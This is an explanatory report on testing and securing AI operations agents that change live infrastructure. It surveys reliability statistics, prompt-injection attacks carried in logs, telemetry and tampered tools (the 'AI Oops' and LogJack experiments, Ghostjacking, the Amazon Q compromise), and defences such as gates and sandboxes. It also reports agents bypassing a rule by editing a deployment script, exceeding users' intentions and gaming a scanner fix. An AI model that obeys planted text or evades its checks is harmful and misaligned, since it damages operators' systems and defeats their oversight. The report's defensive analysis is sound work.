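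Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for airline customer service. All the models had low consistency, and overall reliability improved only slightly across two years of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, which matters in operations because deleting a database before backing it up loses the data. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

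Neither benchmark involves live infrastructure, and the study's newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The study's method is therefore more likely than its scores to apply to current agents that change live infrastructure.

Some benchmarks report the best of several attempts, which is a poor guide for live work because an operator can't rewind an incident and try again. In InfraBench, for example, Claude Fable 5 completed 10 of the 12 tasks perfectly on at least one of three tries.

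Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that high-stakes autonomous work needs a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. Few test programmes are large enough to show that an agent has reached such a rate.

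### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an agent completes *n* test runs without an unsafe change. If each run has the same chance *p* of containing one, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

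The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when *p* is small. After 300 clean runs, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 100. This means that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing 300 clean runs.

The table is for an agent that makes 50 changes a day. The last column uses the average model cost of a GPT-6 Astra trial in Incident-Arena ($3.28) and excludes machine costs.

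| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Unsafe changes at that rate | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | One every 2 days | $980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | One every 20 days | $9,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | One every 200 days | $98,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | One every 5.5 years | $980,000 |

So even after 2,995 clean runs, the agent could still make an unsafe change every 20 days on average. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. If the agent makes one unsafe change during the test, the same claim requires about 4,740 runs instead of 2,995.

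A clean record is equally weak evidence about the future. If an operator starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *n* clean runs the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is only about one half. For the shop, 2,995 clean runs would give roughly even odds of getting through the next 60 days without an unsafe change.

Engineers were asking how much testing is enough long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned that the dependability people demand of critical software often lies at or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time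 Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to show a similar target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing ten copies at once would expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure.

The shop's target is far less demanding. One unsafe change in 20 days is about 0.002 an hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as "low reliability". They also found that testing becomes feasible when a system receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test, and the agent's situation is similar. Even if every run took an hour, 100 copies of the shop could complete 2,995 runs in about 30 hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.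 For an operations agent, it is practical to test enough to rule out an unsafe change rate of 1 in 1,000 runs, and doing so would expose many agents that look safe after 50 good runs.

### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The calculation assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one task have a lot in common. If *n* runs consist of *m* attempts at each task, and $\rho$ measures how alike the attempts at one task are, from 0 to 1, the runs are worth only

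$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Incident-Arena shows how large the effect can be. GPT-6 Astra made 15 attempts at each of 20 tasks and passed 59% of the 300 trials. If these had been independent, the 95% interval would run from about 53 to 65%. The interval that Fu and colleagues report, which allows for the small number of tasks, runs from 43 to 74%. That is about as wide as 38 independent trials would give, and corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.5.

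If unsafe changes clustered by task just as strongly, 2,995 clean runs with 15 attempts per task would count as about 375 independent runs, and the operator could rule out only unsafe-change rates above roughly 1 in 125. Testing a new situation therefore adds more evidence than repeating an old one, although the operator still needs repeats to measure consistency.

Tests may also differ from production in ways that more runs cannot correct. Suppose 2% of the shop's real changes involve an old payment system missing from the test copy, and the agent acts unsafely in 10% of those cases. Those cases alone add 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500, to the live rate of unsafe actions, twice the rate that the test appeared to rule out. Shadow operation helps because it shows which kinds of incident the tests have missed.

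The chance of an unsafe change may not stay constant either. It could rise when several faults overlap, just as repairs became rarer in the SRE-Marathon runs that were more crowded with faults. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing failure rate requires even more testing, because engineers must estimate that rate separately for each condition.

### Testing again after an update

When an agent fails a test, its operator will probably rewrite the instructions or change the model and try again. Butler and Finelli treat each repaired version as a new program. To use the earlier tests as evidence of its reliability, engineers need a mathematical model of how reliability grows as they remove bugs. Such a model is hard to justify for an agent, because a new language model can behave differently on every task, sometimes for the worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went beyond users' intentions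 more often than its predecessor. In InfraBench, average scores ranged from 52.6% to 89.2% when only the model inside Claude Code changed.

The clean-run count should restart after a change of model, instructions, tools or permissions. The operator also has to report how many versions failed before one passed. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a 2,995-run test by luck. If the operator tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

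An operator can restart the count only if it knows when the model has changed. Gao and colleagues fixed the version of every model and excluded services that switch between models without notice. An operator can require its supplier to provide a fixed version and not to switch models without notice. When an update arrives, engineers should test the old and new versions on the same replays and injected faults and compare the results task by task. The new version should also go through shadow operation before it is allowed to make changes. The operator's own systems change too, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time even when the agent stays the same.

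Frequent updates also limit what live experience can prove. If the supplier replaces the model every month, each version makes only about 1,500 changes in the shop. Even a month without failures would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 500.

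## Can false data or hostile text steer an agent's changes?

Most tests of operations agents assume that nobody has tampered with the telemetry. SREGym adds noise but doesn't include attempts to deceive the agent. On a live system, outsiders can write part of what the agent reads. In some experiments, attackers who did this got agents to propose or make harmful changes in about nine out of ten attempts.

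### How outsiders reach an operations agent

Suppose a customer of the shop enters a delivery address that the checkout can't process. The checkout logs an error message that includes the address, so that an engineer can see what went wrong. If the customer typed advice on repairing the shop instead of an address, the agent will read that advice in the log. The customer needs no password for the shop's systems to do this. Logs also record attempted usernames and the web addresses that visitors request. Outsiders write support tickets directly, and anyone in the company may be able to edit a runbook, the team's written repair instructions.

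Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a model should treat as data changes what the model does. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such boundary because it receives both as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C calls the model "inherently confusable". An attacker who confuses an operations agent can use the agent's credentials, which may give access to every service the organization runs.

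Text from a hostile request can reach an agent through logs even after a firewall blocks the request. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack that the security company Tenet demonstrated in August 2026, in which a firewall blocked a request and logged it word for word. When someone asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed the planted text and changed live DNS settings to point to the attacker's domain. This worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations whose setup may be open to the attack. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, and it measured the success rate using an attack it had prepared for this setup.

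### Five kinds of bad evidence

| Problem | In the shop | Most direct defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | A delivery address contains a command for the agent | Remove or mark text from outsiders |
| Falsified telemetry | Someone places hundreds of orders designed to fail, so the error rate rises although nothing is broken | Compare with a signal that outsiders can't influence |
| Compromised tool | The program that reads the shop's settings returns altered values | Control who can change the tool |
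| Stale evidence | The agent reads a pool size of 5 after an engineer has restored it to 50 | Read the value again just before acting |
| Missing evidence | The checkout logs no errors because no orders are reaching it | Require positive signs of health, such as completed orders |

An attacker can steer an agent with falsified telemetry alone, without giving it any instructions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often each has worked. An attacker reports false failures for secure libraries and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would miss these reports because they contain none.

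Stale and missing evidence can mislead an agent without any attacker, as the old state file did at DataTalks.Club.

### The "AI Oops" experiments

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) was the first security analysis of agents used in AI for IT operations (AIOps). The attacker it considers can use only the public side of a website and knows nothing about the agent behind it. An automated tool plants text in the system's records by sending requests that are meant to fail. The text contains a false explanation for the errors and a repair that would weaken the system's security. The failed requests can also set off the alarm that starts the agent, so the agent investigates an incident that the attacker created.

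Pasquini and colleagues attacked a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site, all built as demonstration applications. They tested each application with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, such as downgrading a program to a version with a known security flaw, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was 84% for GPT-4.1 and 96% for GPT-4o. Among the applications, it was lowest on the hotel site (82%), where the only records an attacker could reach distorted the planted text.

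Ten ordinary prompt injections, which order the model to drop its task, all failed against the combination that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as hostile in about half of the runs. A false explanation is harder to reject because it appears to help with the task. Agents also added correct details the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, which would make the bad repair more convincing to an engineer asked to approve it.

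An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the harmful repair, so a person or a gate might still have stopped some of these repairs. The applications also had no real fault, so the agent had no true explanation to weigh against the false one. Both models are now old, and the attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4.1, which suggests that newer models may resist them better.

### Later tests give mixed results

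*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on 32 hostile texts, many disguised as official repair steps, placed in cloud logs and similar records. The test intercepted every command before it could run. When the models had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When told not to carry out repairs, most models never did this, but Llama still did in 30.0% of trials.

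Recognising an attack was not enough to prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the hostile text in 71.9% of trials, yet in 19.4% it issued some other command that Shah's rules classed as dangerous. It issued none on harmless records, so the hostile text probably had some influence. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless records (18%) as on hostile ones (15.6%). Some of the harmless records were reports of resolved incidents that included the commands engineers had used, and an agent that reruns those commands can do damage without any attack.

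Sonnet 4.6 was also the model in Tenet's demonstration, where the attack worked nine times out of ten. A model can therefore resist every hostile text in a fixed set and still be easy to mislead with one written for its situation.

### The Amazon Q Developer compromise

In July 2025 an attacker tampered with an agent's own software, the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds AWS's coding assistant to the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension had a token for its code on GitHub, and the token gave broader access than it should have. The attacker used the token to add malicious code, which was automatically included in version 1.84.0. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the insertion to 13 July and the release to 17 July.

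AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) describes malicious code in Amazon Q containing a prompt that told the assistant to delete files on the user's computer, as well as cloud storage, servers and user accounts. AWS found that customers had received the code but that a syntax error stopped it from running, so it changed no services or customer environments. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the version and told customers to update. Johnivan mentions speculation that a working prompt could have put a million developers at risk, but that figure is the number of people using Amazon Q, not the number likely to have been harmed.

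The customers were lucky, because the code had already passed through the release process when the error stopped it. Cleaning the logs would not have helped, because the hostile prompt arrived inside the tool. AWS has since reported other routes of attack. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) reports that reading a malicious file could lead the assistants to run certain commands without asking for confirmation. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports that a malicious project could run commands automatically once the user had marked it as trusted.

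### Marking or removing untrusted text

The simplest defence is to put tags around each log field and tell the model that everything inside them is data, not instructions. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini as a security analyst reading logs of attacks. Without defences, text planted in the logs misled the model in 26.6% of cases on average. Tags reduced this to 17.3%, tags with a keyword filter to 13.2%, and tags with a fixed set of permitted answers to 11.8%.

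Some results differ sharply from the averages. Text that falsely claimed to come from a security administrator got the model to label 68% of malicious events as harmless. Tags cut this to 15%, but with the fixed set of answers it was 33%. Limiting the answers doesn't help much when the attacker wants one of the permitted ones. Developers can also forget to protect a field. Microsoft protected some text in its development service Azure DevOps but not the descriptions of proposed code changes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*.

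Pasquini and colleagues propose removing all text written by outsiders. Before the agent goes live, their tool, AIOpsShield, sends a harmless marker through every input it can find, then looks for the marker in the telemetry to identify the fields outsiders can write to. It then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, so a planted paragraph in the username field becomes "User#12". The tool treats all text in those fields the same way, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. The same user always gets the same label, so the agent can still see if one user is causing all the errors.

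None of the earlier attacks worked against agents with AIOpsShield. When there was no attack, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. But those runs covered only two faults, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a customer typed. If an unusual character in an address crashes the shop's checkout, the label will hide the cause from the agent. Pasquini and colleagues also acknowledge that AIOpsShield can miss an input nobody found during setup and can't protect against a compromised tool. Removing text also doesn't correct false numbers, so hundreds of deliberately failed orders would still raise the error rate.

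### Recording where evidence came from, and when

An agent can't weigh evidence properly without information about who could have written it. This information, called provenance, is easy to lose when agents work together. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, an agent at the error-tracking service Sentry read a repair planted by an attacker and repeated it as its own finding. A coding agent trusted the finding and ran the attacker's code. If the finding had kept a label showing that it was based on an error report any outsider could submit, the coding agent's software could have refused to act on it.

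*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels, pointers to the full data, and hashes, which are short codes that reveal whether a record has changed. This takes less storage than keeping everything the agent read. A matching hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since the system stored it, and the record may have been false from the start. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) points out that using a standard telemetry format doesn't guarantee that the necessary links are present.

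Each reading also needs a timestamp. A sensible rule is to ignore any reading older than the last change to the component, and to check again immediately before acting. At DataTalks.Club, listing the contents of the state file just before running *terraform destroy* would have shown that it included the live course platform.

### Cross-checking and refusing to act

A second signal helps only if it is independent of the first. Three alerts calculated from the same log are one piece of evidence. The shop could compare its error rate with the payment company's count of completed payments, which a customer can't lower by typing something into a form. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests comparing the number of events sent with the number received, and checking whether a single source accounts for most of the failures.

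A simple calculation shows how much a log line loses in value when outsiders can write it. Let $c$ be the share of incidents with a certain cause, $h$ the chance that a line naming this cause appears when it is the true one, and $f$ the chance that the line appears when it is not. Then

$$P(\text{cause}\mid\text{line}) = \frac{c\,h}{c\,h + (1-c)\,f}$$

Suppose an outdated database version causes 1% of slow checkouts, and a log line about it appears in half of those cases. If the line also appears in one in 1,000 other slow checkouts, then when the agent sees the line, the chance that the version is the cause is 83%. If attackers plant the line in 5% of the other slow checkouts, the chance falls to 9%, and the agent should keep investigating or call an engineer.

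An attacker may also want the agent to do nothing. Pandey and Bhujang found that planted text could lead the model to recommend no action on a real attack. They argue that a recommendation of no action should also require explicit evidence that a program can check. An agent that refuses to act should therefore pass the incident on and leave it open.

### Why filters cannot guarantee safety

Published detection rates depend heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) used attacks from public collections of harmful prompts and raised the share detected from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 texts in LogJack and none of those in the "AI Oops" experiments. It caught the LogJack texts when Shah removed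 the surrounding log format.

An attacker who keeps trying would soon get past even a filter that catches 94.5% of attacks. If each attempt independently has a 5.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.945^k$. That is about 52% after 13 attempts and 94% after 50, and sending a web request costs almost nothing. David C adds that an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways, and warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

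### Checking the action

An attacker has many more ways to word an attack than to harm the shop. A gate that examines only the proposed change can block the deletion of the orders database, whatever argument persuaded the agent. In the earlier model, $H = N \times p \times q$, hostile text raises $p$, the share of proposed changes that would do serious harm. It need not raise $q$, the share of those that get through, as long as the gate doesn't rely on a language model reading the same logs. Least privilege offers similar protection. Shah notes that an agent with read-only tools can't make a harmful change even if hostile text has completely misled it.

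Koutidis and colleagues built a gate of this kind for security work. Their model can only choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or disabling a user account, and ordinary software checks the details and assembles the command. In a live test, the model proposed 41 actions. Four were of the wrong kind, and one had an invalid target, which the software would have rejected. None of the 41 ran, because every action needed manual approval, so the test shows how the limits work but not how often they would prevent harm.

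An attacker can also steer the agent toward a harmful action that the gate allows. For example, a gate that checks only the format of an address would let the agent block the address of the shop's payment company, and the shop could no longer take payments. To catch this, the gate needs a list of the addresses the shop depends on.

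## How can a change be checked before it runs?

The check a change must pass before it runs can range from a simple list of permitted commands, which works instantly, to a mathematical comparison of whole networks, which takes hours.

### What a gate decides

Bilal and colleagues define a gate as a function

$$g(a, E, \Pi, I) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

Here *a* is the proposed change and *E* is the evidence, a record of the agent's tool calls and their results. Π is the operator's policy, and *I* is the set of invariants, which are properties that must stay true through every change. For the slow checkout, *a* might be "set the connection pool to 50", and *E* would include the current setting and the afternoon's deployment. Π might forbid changes to the database, and *I* might require a current backup. The gate denies a change if the required evidence is missing, even if the change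 is good.

The gate has to be independent of the model proposing the change, since a model misled by a false log line will probably also approve the resulting change. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates written in ordinary code for a simulated airline's booking system. Before an agent changes a booking, a gate reads the relevant records and checks the request against a written rule, such as which reservations customers may cancel. It then allows the request or rejects it with a reason. These gates prevented some failures in which the agent would have left wrong data in the system with no error message.

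The gate also has to control the only route to the live system. GPT-6 Astra got around a rule about branches by editing a deployment script, which it could do because it had permission to change the gate. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses a reference monitor, an idea from 1970s computer security. The monitor intercepts every tool call, works out what state the call would produce, and blocks the call if that state breaks the policy. In the shop, the gate would hold the credentials for changing the checkout, and the agent could only send requests to the gate.

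*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested where to put a gate meant to stop an agent from writing data before it completed a verification step. Without a gate, the agent wrote too early in 4.3% of cases, and task success was 46.2%. A gate based on the agent's current task phase left the rate of early writes at 4.4% and cut task success to 20.0%. With the gate on the write command itself, none of 467 writes came too early, and task success was 49.0%.

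### Checking the shop's repair

Free shell access lets an agent run any command an engineer could. A typed action only lets it fill in fixed fields, which ordinary software turns into a command. In the shop, *set_pool* might accept the name of a service from a list and a size between 10 and 80. An agent that entered 5,000 by mistake would get an error, and it couldn't recreate the database because no action exists for that. But typed actions also exclude good repairs that nobody foresaw. In Takayama's test, AWS's agent worked out how to restore a missing firewall rule but wasn't allowed to add it.

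Suppose the agent edits the shop's Terraform files instead. It restores the pool setting and also turns on encryption for the database's storage, which looks like an improvement. But for some databases, Terraform can apply that setting only by deleting the database and creating a new one. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform can do a dry run, which lists the changes it would make without making them. The plan would show that the one-line encryption edit deletes the database.

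An engineer in a hurry may miss that line. With policy as code, a program checks the plan instead. Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy tool, and its tutorial *Terraform* gives each plan a risk score. Creating a group of servers adds 10 points and deleting a group adds 100, while creating a single server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. A plan passes automatically if it scores below 30 and doesn't change permissions. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while one that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and fails.

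If the shop copied these rules, a plan to delete the orders database would score 0 and pass, because the rules give databases no weight. The permissions rule also has a gap, because it matches only the exact resource type *aws_iam*, while Terraform's real types have longer names, such as *aws_iam_role*. This is only a teaching example, but operators can easily leave similar gaps in their own rules. A safer policy would deny the deletion or replacement of anything it doesn't explicitly list, which would stop the encryption edit.

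A change can also satisfy a rule without solving the problem. In an example from *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a security scanner warned that some storage was unencrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead switched off a public network address, which was valid Terraform and looked like a security improvement. A gate that checked for the original problem rejected the change, and the model's second attempt was correct. *TerraProbe* (2026) found that 83.3% of AI-written Terraform repairs cleared the scanner's warning but only 39.6% produced a successful plan. Some scanner rules test only the form of the text, so a repair can pass without changing who has access. *TerraProbe* therefore recommends comparing the plans from before and after the repair.

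An invariant can catch a change that breaks no rule about deletions. Suppose the shop's database accepts 200 connections, and the catalogue and the basket may each use up to 70. The sizes of the three pools then have to satisfy

$$c_{\text{catalogue}} + c_{\text{basket}} + c_{\text{checkout}} \le 200$$

With 50 connections for the checkout, the total is 190. An agent that assumes a bigger pool is safer might choose 80, bringing the total to 220. The form permits 80, and the plan would show it as an ordinary edit. Nothing would break until all three services were busy, and then the database would start refusing connections, including some from the catalogue.

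Some mistakes appear only over several steps. A rule that lets the agent remove one checkout copy at a time would let it remove all four in four steps. *Soteria* (2026) checks the agent's whole plan before the first step, using Dafny, a programming language with tools for proving that programs meet their specifications. It proves that every tool call meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible course of events obeys the policy. If a plan stopped the old checkout and covered only the case where the new one starts correctly, it would fail the second test.

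### Proving that the rest of a network stays the same

Network engineers were verifying changes mathematically long before language-model agents existed. One such method is Rela, which Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Network Verification*, developed to compare a network before and after a change. The engineer states which traffic should move and where it should go, and Rela checks that all other traffic keeps its old path. For each flow of traffic *f*, the rule is

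$$\text{path}_{\text{after}}(f) = \begin{cases} \text{the new route} & \text{if } f \text{ should move} \\ \text{path}_{\text{before}}(f) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rela represents the possible paths as finite automata, which are diagrams whose routes correspond exactly to those paths. Standard algorithms can decide whether two automata describe the same set of paths. Rela then either proves that the change follows the rule or lists the flows that break it. If the shop moved its catalogue traffic to another cable and a typo also diverted its payments, the list would include the payments, even if nobody had written a rule about them.

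A real change to a large cloud provider's network took engineers four attempts over three weeks. The first attempt had no effect on the intended traffic. The second moved it, but a typo also diverted other traffic. After fixing the typo, the engineers discovered that the moved traffic was passing through a region it was supposed to avoid. They had missed this in the second attempt because they were reading 46 groups of differences by hand. When Xu and colleagues later ran Rela on the second attempt, it reported both mistakes at once.

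Xu and colleagues also applied Rela to every high-risk change that the network's technical committee had reviewed between June 2023 and January 2024. They could fully express the intended effect on traffic paths for 97% of these changes. Half took at most 93 seconds to check, four in five took less than 20 minutes, and the slowest took 150 minutes. A simulator first had to compute the paths before and after the change, which took another 140 minutes. This is acceptable for planned maintenance but far too slow for a repair during an outage.

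The proof also depends on the simulator's accuracy. It covers the paths of traffic seen in the previous hour, and it doesn't show whether the links have enough capacity. Simulator errors and harmless side effects caused false alarms, so the engineers had to add exceptions to the rule. An exception that is too broad could later mask a real mistake. Engineers wrote all these changes, but the proof would apply equally to a change written by an agent.

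### Trying a change in a copy

Suppose the shop's agent undoes the entire afternoon deployment instead of restoring only the pool setting. The change deletes nothing, and the pool returns to a permitted 50. But the deployment had also introduced a new format for storing orders, which the older checkout program can't read. If nobody has written a rule about order formats, engineers can discover this only by running the old program on recent orders. They can do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment for trying changes, so that only test orders fail.

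Copies vary in how much they include. In *Aether*, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) rank four kinds of network copy. Mathematical models can cover large networks but leave out traffic. Simulators include traffic, and emulators run real router software but need far more computing power. A physical replica is the most faithful but can cover only a small part of the network.

Aether itself uses AI agents to plan and run tests on a digital twin, a copy of the live network that it keeps up to date with telemetry. In its evaluation, Aether caught every faulty change and took 6 to 7 minutes. The evaluation included past incidents at an internet provider and eight artificial scenarios, each with one faulty change. Eight different faults are too few for strong conclusions. If they were a random sample, catching all eight would be compatible with Aether missing up to 31% of faulty changes.

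### GuardedAct

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that combines typed actions with a sandbox. A language model receives a diagnosis, a map of how services depend on each other, and recent telemetry. It then proposes repairs of five types: restarting a service, draining it (letting it finish its current work but sending it no more), shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests, or rolling back a configuration. In the sandbox, simple stand-ins for the services replay the last five minutes of telemetry, and the system simulates the 60 seconds after each proposed repair.

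GuardedAct calculates the blast radius of a repair *a* as

$$B(a) = \sum_{s} w(s)\,p(s \mid a)$$

The sum covers services within three steps of the repair's target. The weight $w(s)$ reflects how much traffic service *s* receives, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the fraction of the simulated minute for which it is degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest requests take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. A second formula gives the "rollback confidence":

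$$RC(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,(1 - r(a))$$

Here $B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the repairs considered for the incident, and $r(a)$ is a fixed score for how easily engineers can undo that type of repair, ranging from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for a configuration rollback. GuardedAct runs the repair if $RC$ is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

Cai and colleagues tested five faults in a demonstration social network, with 100 trials of each. They compared GuardedAct with a model that ran its own commands, a fixed runbook, and a model limited to the five repair types but without a sandbox.

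| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Healthy services harmed | Average recovery time | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs its own commands | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Typed actions, no sandbox | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

Typed actions alone accounted for more than half of the reduction in harm and added no time. The rest came from the sandbox, the rollback-confidence rule and human review together, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Cai and colleagues don't explain who reviewed the escalated repairs or how long this took. The average recovery time was only about nine seconds longer than with typed actions alone, and the simulation accounts for eight of those seconds, whereas an engineer woken at night would need much longer.

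The rollback-confidence formula can also make a repair look safe simply because the agent proposed a much worse one. Suppose the shop's agent considers restarting the checkout, with a blast radius of 0.15, and restarting the database, with a blast radius of 1.8. The checkout restart scores 1 − (0.15/1.8) × 0.9, or about 0.93, and runs automatically. If it were the only repair under consideration, its own blast radius would be the largest, so it would score 0.10 and go to a person. A configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, so it always runs automatically at the default threshold, even if the simulated checkout fails for the full minute.

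Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced harm from 12% to less than 2%, but it also lowered recovery from 94% to 65% and increased the share of repairs sent to a person from 5% to 80%. Removing the rule lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 94% recovery at a threshold of 0.3. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only five faults in one application and that the map of dependencies may be incomplete. They also warn that a wrong diagnosis may lead GuardedAct to run a harmless-looking repair on the wrong service.

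### Choosing whether to act

GuardedAct's model proposes repairs even when the best response might be to do nothing. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, give their system three alternatives to a repair: it can escalate to a person, wait for more evidence, or deliberately take no action. They treat the choice as a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which each action brings a reward and a cost and changes the situation. The system looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

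$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

The reward *r* is 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and negative for a failed repair. The cost *c* counts false remediations, meaning repairs that fail or make things worse. The factor γ gives later steps less weight, and ε is the limit on false remediations, which was 0.10 in the main test. In training, the penalty for false remediations keeps rising while they exceed this limit. The system learns only from records of past decisions, because trying out repairs on a live system could cause an outage.

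A second check scores each repair on its blast radius, the chance that an undo would fail, and the uncertainty, measured by how much five prediction models disagree. If any score is over its limit, the system rejects the repair. Separate scores matter because two repairs can be equally likely to work but carry very different risks. In one example, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70% chance of success. The restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache.

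In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. A fixed runbook chose a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The new system rejected the restart because the action's irreversibility score of 0.59 was above the limit of 0.55. It drained the connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

Dai and colleagues tested their method on Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system with 41 services, using 8,320 recorded decisions from 1,664 incidents. The table includes some of their baselines.

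| Method | Resolved | False remediation | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Learned policy with a single risk limit | 77.6% | 13.2% | 28.4% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The false-remediation rate was 11.2% with a budget of 10%, and 7.8% with a budget of 5%. The constraint therefore influences the system's behaviour but doesn't keep the rate within budget, and Dai and colleagues say it isn't a formal guarantee. The budget also counts a failed attempt to clear a cache and the loss of a database as one false remediation each.

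Escalation lowers the false-remediation rate because a decision to call a person can't be a failed repair. If the 11.2% covers all decisions, at least 17.6% of the repairs the system made were false remediations, which is close to the runbook's 18.3%. "Resolved" also includes incidents that people fixed after an escalation. But more frequent escalation doesn't fully explain the system's advantage over the other learned methods. When Dai and colleagues adjusted the learned methods to escalate about 34% of the time, their own method still had the lowest false-remediation rate, 11.4% compared with 13.8% for the next best.

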